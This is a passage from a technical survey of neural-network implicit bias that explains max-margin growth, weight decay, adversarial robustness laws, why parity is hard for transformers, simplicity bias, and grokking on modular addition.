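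Suppose f = wx, and the inputs −1 and 1 have labels −1 and 1. For large w the loss is about e^(−w), so the weight grows as dw/dt = e^(−w). If w starts at zero, then w = ln(1 + t).

| Training time | Weight | Width of the climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.24 |

To halve the width, training has to run for the square of the time.

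Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights of every linear classifier grow in this way if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gets every example right. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + a remainder

For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. It defines the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Gradient descent approaches this boundary because an example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the effect of one with a score of 20, so eventually only the nearest examples matter.

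After t steps, the nearest examples have a score of about ln t, so the predicted probability rises from 10% to 90% over a fraction 2.2/ln t of the gap between the classes. After 10,000 steps that fraction is about a quarter, whatever the gap's width. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the norm of the weights while slowly turning them towards the maximum-margin direction.

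So the weights grow without limit, but the function approaches a multiple of the one with the smallest weights. The preference for small weights still determines where the boundary lies, though it no longer limits the slope. This result depends on the optimiser and the loss. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not approach the maximum-margin direction even after two million epochs. Training with losses that fall only polynomially with the score does not lead to that direction either.

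They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm only doubled when training ran for eighty times as many epochs. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out images more than doubled, even though the share of wrong answers fell. As the scores grow, so does the network's confidence, including on the examples it still gets wrong. A misclassified example has a loss of 1.3 if its score is 1 on the wrong side, and 5.0 if its score is 5. A rising validation loss may therefore reflect larger weights rather than more wrong answers.

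### Deep networks and weight decay

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deep networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, this power is L. Lyu and Li divide the lowest score on the correct side by the norm of all the weights, raised to the power L. Once the training loss is below a certain threshold, a smoothed version of this ratio keeps rising as training continues.

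In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that keep the network's output at least 1 away from zero, on the correct side, for every example. Drabik and colleagues solved this problem for one input. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a minimum, and some of their networks got stuck above it.

The scores of such a network also grow roughly like ln t, but the weights grow only like the L-th root of ln t. With ten layers, increasing every weight by 7% doubles all the scores, so a deep classifier can become much sharper while its weights barely grow.

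Weight decay stops the growth. In the example with one weight, the gradient of a (λ/2)·w² penalty cancels the gradient of the loss when 1/(1 + e^w) = λw. For λ = 0.01 this happens at w = 3.4, where the climb is 1.3 wide. For λ = 0.0001 it happens at w = 7.2, where the climb is 0.61 wide, and training without the penalty would reach this weight by time 1,400. Reducing weight decay a hundredfold makes the climb only about half as wide, whereas it would make the ramp that fits a step under squared error ten times narrower. Any fixed amount of weight decay also changes the direction slightly. Soudry and colleagues note that the penalised solution generally differs from the maximum-margin one but approaches it as λ goes to zero.

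### Adversarial examples as an objection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, to change a network's answer. The alteration to an image can be too small for people to notice. *Evidence Sets* (2021), an Alignment Forum post about the preferences built into neural networks, suggested that a single training step changes a network's decisions only gradually. The writer Gwern objected in a comment that adversarial examples "should lead to extreme doubt on any claims of NN 'smoothness'". If altering a few pixels can change a network's answer from "cat" to "dog", a training step that alters every weight might do the same. The post's author withdrew the suggestion.

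The growth of the weights cannot be the explanation. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that rescaling a classifier's scores changes their slope but none of its answers, so we learn little from the slope alone. They instead measure the distance from an input to the nearest point with a different answer. For a score f whose steepest slope is S, this distance is at least |f|/S. Doubling the scores doubles both |f| and S, so this bound stays the same.

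Even a gentle function can have adversarial examples if it has many inputs. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels and that every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The function has no kinks, and its steepest slope is 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, typically changes the score by about 0.01. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the score changes by 1, a hundred times as much. When another commenter expected networks with sparse activity to resist such attacks, the *Evidence Sets* author made a similar distinction, replying that a network may filter out random noise well and still fail in the worst case.

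A function can also have a small slope on average and still be very steep in a few places. Bubeck and Sellke note in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. With 20 inputs, a ball with half the radius of another has about a millionth of its volume. A function that is zero except for a bump the size of the smaller ball around each of a thousand training points in the larger one is therefore flat almost everywhere.

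The objection therefore refutes the claim that trained networks vary gently in every direction around every input, but not the evidence about which waves a network learns first or how its output varies along lines between data points. A steep direction has little effect on those measurements if the data hardly vary along it.

Such steep directions may exist even without training. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that small changes to the input can greatly change the output of networks with random weights, if the depth is fixed and the layers' widths do not differ too much. Trained networks do not have random weights, though, and training can add another weakness.

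### Smaller weights, steeper function

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient descent can produce a fragile classifier when a robust one exists. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has one of two labels. The cluster centres are √d from the origin and nearly at right angles to one another.

A robust network has one neuron for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps it inactive on the other clusters. Only one neuron is active near any example, so the output is sensitive in only one direction. A smaller network has one neuron for each label, pointing along the sum of the cluster centres with that label. Each neuron responds to every cluster with its label, which makes the output sensitive to all k directions.

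Take 24 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half with each label, and suppose that the clusters are tiny and their centres exactly at right angles. The centres are then 141 apart. If both networks output 1 or −1 at the centres, they compare as follows:

| Network | Half the sum of squared weights, without biases | Steepest slope around a centre | Distance from a centre to the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
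| One neuron per cluster | 0.48 | 0.02 | 71 |
| One neuron per label | 0.07 | 0.05 | 20 |

The second network has about a seventh of the first's weight penalty, but it is more than twice as steep. Merging neurons lowers the penalty here, as merging kinks of the same sign did in one dimension. The first network can have larger weights without becoming steep because its neurons are never active together near the data.

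The theorem by Frei and colleagues covers every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the first-order conditions described by Lyu and Li. With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, these networks classify nearly all new examples correctly. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, an input change whose length is of order √(d/k) flips nearly every answer, while the robust network withstands changes of order √d. Apart from its sign, the same change works on all examples and on all such networks, however wide they are.

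This is compatible with the result that gradient descent increases the margin, because "margin" has a different meaning for networks with several layers. For a linear classifier, it is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For a network with several layers, it is the score relative to the size of the weights, so the margin can be large even when the boundary is close to the data. Lyu and Li suggested that longer training could make networks more robust, but for clustered data, the network that training approaches in the limit is itself fragile.

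Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, tracked how a network with fixed output weights changes during training. When the weights started small, a setting in which neurons gather along shared directions, each neuron's weights came to approximate an average of the cluster centres with its label. Perturbations of order √(d/k) could again change the network's output. When the researchers instead gave each cluster its own label, the network learned the clusters separately, and combining its outputs into the original two labels gave a classifier that was robust to perturbations up to order √d. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they also found averaged features, and finer labels again made the networks more robust.

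Changing the neurons can have the same effect. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that gradient descent then finds a robust network for clustered data. So the fragility comes from the combination of training method, neuron type and labels, not from gradient descent alone.

### The law of robustness

In the cluster example, a small robust network exists and training misses it. When the labels are noisy, a small network that fits them cannot be gentle at all, however we choose its weights. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model with p adjustable numbers that fits n examples with d inputs more closely than the noise level allows for the true function must have a steepest slope of at least about

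√(nd/p)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the noise and on how closely the model fits. They call the result the law of robustness. A model needs only about n parameters to fit n labels, but its steepest slope is then at least of order √d. Keeping that slope at order 1 takes about nd parameters. For 60,000 examples with 100 inputs, that is 6 million parameters instead of 60,000.

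The proof starts with one fixed function whose slope is at most S. On high-dimensional data such as points on a sphere, nearly all of the function's outputs are close to their average, a property called isoperimetry. The function can therefore hardly be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, and the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/S²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent roughly e^p different functions, again ignoring logarithms. We can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least nd/S², which gives the formula.

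About nd parameters are also enough. If the training points are at least 1 apart, we can centre a bump on each one, as high as its label and falling to zero within a distance of 1. The sum of these bumps fits any set of labels and has a moderate slope, and storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. This function only memorises the training data, since it outputs zero for every input far from it. So a gentle slope doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a rule.

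Bubeck and Sellke tentatively applied the law to real images. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If that number is 15 to 150, the law implies that a network needs roughly one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by another group, the accuracy under attack of networks trained to resist attacks rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. Gwern cited this gap as support for the objection. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

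The law depends on the noise. Without noise, a small and gentle function might fit the data perfectly. The law also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise, as Boursier and Flammarion's networks did when their neurons had gathered in two directions. The law concerns the steepest slope, and the trade-off doesn't hold for every measure of smoothness. For two-layer networks, Bubeck and Sellke point to a proof that a network can be as small as possible and also have the lowest possible Barron norm. That norm is closely related to the representation cost, which reflects the total size of the weights rather than the steepest slope.

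The original conjecture was about two-layer networks with weights of any size, which Bubeck and Sellke's proof does not cover. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, when the data lie on a sphere or come from a Gaussian distribution. The steepest slope must be at least of order √(n/k) for k up to n, where k is now the number of distinct creases. Huge weights that cancel do not get around this bound, because two different creases cannot cancel along their whole length. A crease where the slope changes by s therefore forces the function to have a slope of at least s/2 somewhere nearby.

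Shmalo's theorem shows that the two preferences in the usual explanation conflict when a network has to fit noise, because having fewer distinct neurons makes the network steeper. On 10,000 noisy examples, the minimum slope is about ten times as high for a network with 100 creases as for one with 10,000. The theorem does not extend to all deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with unbounded weights and an unusual activation function that violates the law.

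Other work has relaxed the assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded data, but the guaranteed slope is only √(n/p). *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original √(nd/p) for some data with more extreme values than a Gaussian produces, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), another extension covers the common classification losses.

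Von Berg and colleagues proved a version for the classifier's answers, which jump from one label to another. If a classifier with p parameters fits noisy labels, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most about √(p/(nd)), so a large average distance again requires about nd parameters. They tested this prediction on networks with four or eight hidden layers and up to 2,048 neurons per layer, all with at least 99% accuracy on the training images. To estimate the distance, they made increasingly large adversarial changes to each image until the classifier's answer changed.

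On CIFAR-10, wider networks had decision boundaries farther from the images and were also more accurate on new images, while the usual weight norms did not follow accuracy in the same way. The distance also grew with width in handwritten-digit networks whose neurons were true step functions. These distance estimates are upper limits, since a better attack might find a closer boundary. They also do not explain why training used the extra neurons to move the boundary away from the data, which does not happen at any width in the networks covered by Frei and colleagues' theorem. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent is biased toward such boundaries.

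## Parity and other functions of bits

A classifier can give discrete answers using a score that changes gradually, as long as its inputs lie well away from the boundary between classes. This isn't always possible when the inputs are strings of bits. Parity, for example, depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so flipping any single bit changes the answer. A network that applies its correct answer for one string to the strings one flip away will therefore be wrong on all of them.

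### Sensitivity, degree and weight

Sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, is n for parity and 1 for copying the first bit. In a majority vote, a flip changes the output only when the other bits are tied. With 31 bits, the other 30 are tied 14% of the time, which gives a sensitivity of 4.5. For large n, the sensitivity of majority is about 0.8·√n. A function whose outputs are assigned by coin toss has a sensitivity of about n/2, so parity is about twice as sensitive as a random function, even though it can be described in one line.

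If we write each bit as 1 or −1, every function of bits is a unique weighted sum of products of bits, and the number of bits in a product is the counterpart to frequency. The majority of three bits, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The degree of a function is the number of bits in its largest product. Its sensitivity is the sum, over all products, of the squared coefficient times the number of bits, which for the majority of three bits is 3·(1/4)·1 + (1/4)·3 = 1.5. Parity is the product of all n bits, so it corresponds to the highest possible frequency.

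According to Hahn and Rofin, Abbe and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks generalise with functions of the lowest possible degree. For example, if x₂ is 1 in every training example, the functions x₁ and x₁x₂ fit the data equally well, and a network with this bias learns x₁, the lower-degree function. Abbe and colleagues proved such a bias for two simplified kinds of model, but their evidence for transformers came from three example functions.

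The size of the weights alone does not explain why parity should be hard. Parity depends only on the number of ones, s, and the zigzag

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as s increases. It needs n neurons, and half the sum of its squared weights, excluding biases, comes to (2n − 1)·√n when each neuron is scaled to minimise it. For 31 bits that is 340, about the price of a single ramp of width 0.006. Majority costs 11 by the same method, and copying the first bit costs 1. So a network with moderate weights can compute parity, and the harder problem is finding those weights.

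### A few relevant bits among many

In the most studied version, the label is the parity of k bits out of n, and the network has to find out which ones. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets. Each example rules out about half of those that remain, so about 15 examples are enough in principle. But the parity of any wrong set matches the label exactly half the time, so a set that is wrong in only one bit scores no better than any other wrong set. Any method that learns from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, therefore needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k. When the labels have no noise, this difficulty comes from the method, because Gaussian elimination solves the same problem quickly.

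In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. They drew new random strings at every step. For n up to 30 and k up to 4, every kind of network learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, given a suitable learning rate. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The exponent increased for larger n.

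In almost all cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded much earlier than usual, and the time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw. Both results are evidence against explaining the sudden fall as a random search that eventually gets lucky.

The gradient contains a faint signal from the start. Take a single ReLU neuron with 31 inputs, all with weight 1, and a loss that rewards agreement with the label. Barak and colleagues show that the average gradient is larger for the weights of the relevant bits than for the others. From the formula for majority we can work out by how much:

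| Relevant bits | Gradient, relevant bit | Gradient, other bit | Examples needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 200 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | about 200,000 |

The last column follows from the noise, since a single example changes the gradient by about 1. In general, the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1). Barak and colleagues used this to prove that a ReLU network learns the parity, but the proof requires special starting weights and very large batches. In the experiments, many networks learned with one example per step.

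They explain the sudden drop with a simpler network, which splits the bits into k groups with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1, the weights of the relevant bits grow as dw/dt = w^(k−1), while the others stay at 1 on average. The same accelerating growth delays learning in deep networks with small starting weights. With 100 bits per group, the relevant weight has to stand out against 99 others before the output is useful. The error remains above 49% for about two thirds of the training time when k = 3, and for 96% of it when k = 4.

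Progress during the plateau is measurable. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the error stayed flat, and this measure behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. A narrow network in the lazy regime could not learn this way, because a fixed kernel method needs about n^k features to represent all the candidate parities. Barak and colleagues also observed grokking when they trained on a limited set of examples with weight decay.

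### Why long parities are hard for transformers

If the label depends on all n bits, there is no subset to find, but the function is still hard for transformers. A transformer combines information across positions through attention, which computes weighted averages. When an average covers n positions, flipping one bit changes it by only about 1/n. The network can turn this small change into a complete change of the output by using large weights. It can also use layer normalisation, since dividing by a spread of 0.001 magnifies every difference a thousandfold.

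Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer has to do at least one of the two:

C · E[B²] ≥ sensitivity/√(n·ln n) − H/n

Here B is the magnification by layer normalisation, multiplied over all layers, E is the average over all strings, and H is the number of attention heads. C increases with the size of the weights, exponentially for some of the attention weights. For parity, the main term on the right is 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000, so the weights or the magnification must grow with the length of the input. For majority, this term stays below 1, although strings with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros still need strong magnification.

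Their other theorem concerns what happens when the weights change slightly. Let Δ be the average squared change in the output when we shift the weights by a small random amount. If the outputs are 1 and −1, then for long inputs

Δ ≥ sensitivity/n − L·e^(−Ω(d))

where L is the number of layers and d, the width, must be more than 12 times L. The last term is negligible in wide networks. For parity the bound is then about 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. However small the shift, there is an input length beyond which it ruins the function. For majority and for the first bit, sensitivity/n falls to zero, so the theorem sets no limit.

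If a network depends on a spread of 0.001, a slight change in its weights can raise the spread to 0.01 and cut the magnification from 1,000 to 100. Solutions for parity therefore lie in very steep minima, where training with large steps cannot settle.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, the damage from small random changes to the weights rose steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the mean of all bits, the damage was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, the steepness rose sharply just as the loss collapsed.

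Afterwards, weight decay shrank the weights, but the magnification by layer normalisation increased to compensate. The network still computed parity, so its function was no less sensitive with the smaller weights.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, with labels from random functions. The networks' answers on the remaining strings made the whole function less sensitive than the original, and the effect was stronger with fewer training examples. This is direct evidence of a bias towards low sensitivity. The theorems are weaker evidence about learning, because they describe the region around a solution rather than how training reaches it, and they hold only in the limit of long inputs. Hahn and Rofin also left out runs that failed to converge, so their measurements don't show how often training fails.

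### One bit at a time

According to earlier experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, recurrent networks learn parity easily and continue to get it right on longer strings. These networks read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running state, so at each step they only have to combine the parity so far with the next bit. That function has a sensitivity of 2, and the figure for its zigzag is 4.2 however long the string is. The number of steps grows with the length of the input, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Hahn and Rofin suspect that the difficulty affects any network that processes the whole input in parallel with limited depth.

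A transformer can work in the same way if it writes out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Hahn and Rofin trained one to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. They proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded. In their experiment, the minima remained flat even at lengths of about 300.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a corresponding result about training a one-layer transformer to learn the parity of k unknown bits. Without intermediate steps, any gradient method with finite precision needs a very large number of updates. When the loss includes the intermediate parities and training supplies the correct earlier steps, one update is enough. If the model has to generate the steps itself, it can still learn efficiently with extra data that let it check them.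 *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) notes an earlier result of the same kind for recurrent networks, which found that splitting parity into subtasks makes it learnable from a polynomial number of examples.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, approach the question through flat minima. They build a transformer by hand to compute a sum of ω parities of D bits each. The steepness of its minimum grows at most as ω·D³, so going from 2 bits to 20 can multiply it by a thousand. They then bound the error on new data for any network that fits the training set with smaller weights and a flatter minimum than theirs. For the parity of a whole string, this bound grows in proportion to the string's length with chain of thought and exponentially without it.

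Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning in a single pass must fail. The fully proved version is also very loose. In one case it requires about two billion training examples to guarantee anything, while a version that replaces one term with a measurement requires 8,192. In the experiments, however, the gap between training error and error on new data did grow faster than linearly with D. The networks could learn parities of at most five bits, and those took many times longer to learn than smaller ones.

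Intermediate steps help only if they break up the hard part of the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a start node. The model receives all the connections in random order and the end node of one path, and must write out that path from the start. The answer has many steps, but only the first node is difficult to choose. During training, the model is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can find every later node by looking up one connection, and it never learns to search. As a result, it picks the right path no more often than chance.

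Frydenlund made small versions of the puzzle learnable by hiding or replacing some of the supplied nodes, which forced the model to practise searching over shorter distances. Other researchers had shown that parity can be rewritten as a puzzle of this kind, so the puzzle is at least as hard as parity. But Frydenlund found little evidence that sensitivity made the puzzle hard. Splitting up a task may therefore help even when sensitivity doesn't explain why the task is difficult.

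### Random networks and short descriptions

By description length parity is very simple, so a preference for short descriptions would favour it. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis, examines this kind of preference in networks with random weights. There are 2^128 functions of seven bits, about 3·10^38, so a network that treated them all alike would practically never produce the same one twice. In 2018 Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random networks produce some simple functions very often. The probability P(f) of a function f was at most about

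P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant)

where K(f) is the length of its shortest description. The shortest possible program is impossible to compute in general, so they estimated K by compressing the list of the function's 128 outputs.

The argument for the bound goes back to Leonid Levin's work on the theory of programs. If randomly drawn weights produce a function with probability 1/1,024, we can assign it a code of about 10 bits, because at most 1,024 functions can be that common. That code, plus a description of the network and how its weights are drawn, fully describes the function. So a function with no short description cannot be common. Describing the network and the draw adds the same length to every function's description, and the bound is useful only if that length is small.

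A function with a short description can still be extremely rare, because the bound is only an upper limit. The bound also applies to each function separately. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions can together account for most of the probability even if each is unlikely.

Mingard's experiments used ten-layer tanh networks with random weights at two scales, one eight times the other. With the smaller scale, the two effects nearly cancelled, and random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any level of complexity. With the larger scale, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones.

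After training on half of the 128 strings, the networks that started with larger weights made far more errors on simple targets than those that started with smaller weights, but both did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights may also change how the weights move during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the random functions. In ReLU networks, the scale of the initial weights hardly affected the preference for simple functions, which agrees with what Teney and colleagues found for frequency.

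Marty and colleagues propose that networks favour a longer rule only when its better predictions save more bits than its extra length adds. If so, the preference also depends on the amount of data. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits plus 0.1 bits per example, while an exact rule takes 1,000 bits and adds none per example. The exact rule takes fewer bits in total once there are more than 9,000 examples. The researchers tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where colour partly predicted the label and shape predicted it better. Networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew, in line with the calculation.

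### Weight norm as the length of a formula

In a network with suitably restricted weights, the size of the weights is itself a description length. Any function of bits can be written as a list of conditions joined by OR, each of which joins bits or negated bits by AND. The parity of two bits, for example, is

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

The length of this formula is 4, the total number of times bits appear in it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses such formulas to show that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) neurons can express every function of n bits.

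Mingard allows only the values −1, 0 and 1 for the weights in the first layer and sets the biases so that each neuron computes one condition. For instance, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The second layer computes the OR of these conditions, and the network can negate the result. Each nonzero weight in the first layer stands for one bit in the formula, so the smallest sum of squared first-layer weights equals the length of the shortest formula.

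This measure ranks functions differently from the others:

| Function of seven bits | Sensitivity | Shortest formula | Cost in an ordinary ReLU network, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 32 | 14 |
| Majority | 2.2 | 140 | 5.3 |
| Parity of all seven bits | 7 | 448 | 34 |

Majority is less sensitive than the parity of four bits but has a much longer formula. The formula for the parity of n bits has length n·2^(n−1), whereas the complexity of the zigzag grows only as n^1.5, because ordinary weights let one neuron partly cancel another. Parity's high complexity here is therefore partly due to the restricted network.

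In the same network, the function that copies the first bit is rare even though it is simple, with a formula of length 1. The network computes it only if every neuron in use includes x₁ in its condition. A random neuron does so with probability about 1/3, so with 64 neurons the function's probability is below 10^(−30). A function that picks out a single string of seven bits is far more common, although its formula is seven times as long.

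Weight decay multiplies the probability of each function by about e^(−λ·length), which directly favours short formulas. Gradient descent does not work with discrete weights, so Mingard mainly used a random search that accepts changes according to their effect on the error and the weights. When the target was the parity of four of the seven bits, the network reached 89% accuracy on new strings without weight decay. With λ = 0.01 it reached 100%, and its weights encoded the shortest formula for the target, which has eight conditions. Weight decay led to a sharp, discrete rule in this case because that rule had the shortest formula that fit the data.

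For parities of more than four bits, weight decay no longer helped. With all seven bits, more training data even made the predictions worse, because the shortest formula tends to give an unseen string the same answer as its neighbours, as a smooth function does, while under parity the neighbours have the opposite answer. Suppose that the training set includes all seven neighbours of an unseen string. If the correct answer for that string is 0, its neighbours all have the answer 1, and the formula becomes shorter if one of their conditions also covers the unseen string, so it wrongly predicts 1. If the correct answer is 1, covering the string would need an extra condition, so the shortest formula wrongly predicts 0.

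### Circuits and programs

The link is looser for ordinary networks, which have continuous weights and many layers. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) compares networks that have residual connections with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The size of a function is the number of gates a circuit needs to approximate it to within an error ε. Jacot measures a network by a sum over its weights in which each weight counts in proportion to its influence on the output. If this sum is R, randomly removing all but about R²/ε² of the connections changes the output by only about ε. A network with a small R therefore corresponds to a small circuit.

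In the other direction, a small circuit gives a network with a small R, but only if the function is also smooth enough. Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so 1,000 gates might become a million. A tiny circuit can compute a step function, because it only has to compare a number with a threshold, but the jump violates the smoothness condition. This measure therefore combines both meanings of simple, having a short description and being smooth.

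Jacot also shows that, for functions that need more than about 1/ε² gates, averaging several functions of similar complexity raises the complexity by at most a constant factor. This might let continuous optimisation search for small circuits, which is otherwise a very hard discrete problem. But Jacot does not prove that gradient descent succeeds, and R differs from the sum of squares that weight decay penalises.

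Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, obtains an exact link for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store every weight with a fixed number of digits. For functions with long shortest programs, the smallest weight norm, in suitable units, approaches

K/log₂K

where K is the length of the shortest program in bits. For a program of a million bits that is about 50,000. The logarithm appears because the information lies mostly in which weights are nonzero, and specifying the position of one weight among N takes about log₂N bits.

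Such a looped network can compute parity with a small penalty, because it can process strings of any length by repeating the same step with one fixed set of weights. The same kind of penalty is therefore among the highest for parity in Mingard's network and among the lowest in Musat's. Musat's theorem describes only the smallest weights that can compute a function, not the weights that training finds. The link is also hard to extend to random networks. Musat proved that if we draw the weights of ever larger looped networks independently, either hardly any of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever output anything.

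## Modular addition: a discrete rule learned through smooth waves

The parity of two bits is the remainder after dividing their sum by 2. Modular addition is the same operation with a larger divisor. With a divisor of 113, 60 + 70 gives 17. This rule is as discrete as parity, because changing either number always changes the answer. Yet small transformers can learn it perfectly from less than a third of all pairs, and weight decay usually helps.

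The network receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these lists are equally far apart (√2), so the input doesn't indicate that 60 comes just before 61. The network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers and picks the highest.

### Success on unseen pairs comes late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the table for division modulo 97. This operation has the same structure as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network fitted the training pairs in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half of the table hardly improved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. They named this late success grokking.

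The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using various shares of the table. At around 25–30%, removing each percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% accuracy on unseen pairs by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. With much more data, accuracy on training pairs and on unseen pairs rose together. Weight decay improved generalisation more than anything else they tried, and the network needed less than half as much data with it as with most of the alternatives. It was not essential, though, since the run on division used none.

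### Numbers on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. They found that it places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round k times in equal steps, so the number a lies at the angle A = 2πka/113.

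1. It looks up cos A and sin A for the first number, and cos B and sin B for the second.
2. It adds the angles, using cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, at angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C. This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.
4. It adds up these values over all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

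Moving around the circle accounts for the remainder, because 130 steps lead to the same point as 17. The attention layer and the ReLU neurons compute the products in step 2. The output layer computes step 3, which needs only a weighted sum with fixed weights.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the others. With k = 1, the answers next to the right one score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015 of the wave's amplitude. Any other single frequency gives the same margin, because it only arranges the same 113 points in a different order. With k = 14, for instance, the closest scores belong to the answers 8 above and 8 below the right one. But numbers 8 apart lie almost opposite each other on the circle with k = 35, so adding the two waves puts the scores of these answers far below that of the right one.

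The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If every wave has an amplitude of 1, the scores are:

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead, as a share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.15% |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 2.2% |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 18% |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 48% |

Combining several waves lets the network use much smaller weights. For the right answer to score 10 higher than every other answer, a single wave needs an amplitude of about 6,500, while five waves need an amplitude of only about 4 each.

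### Smooth in a learned space

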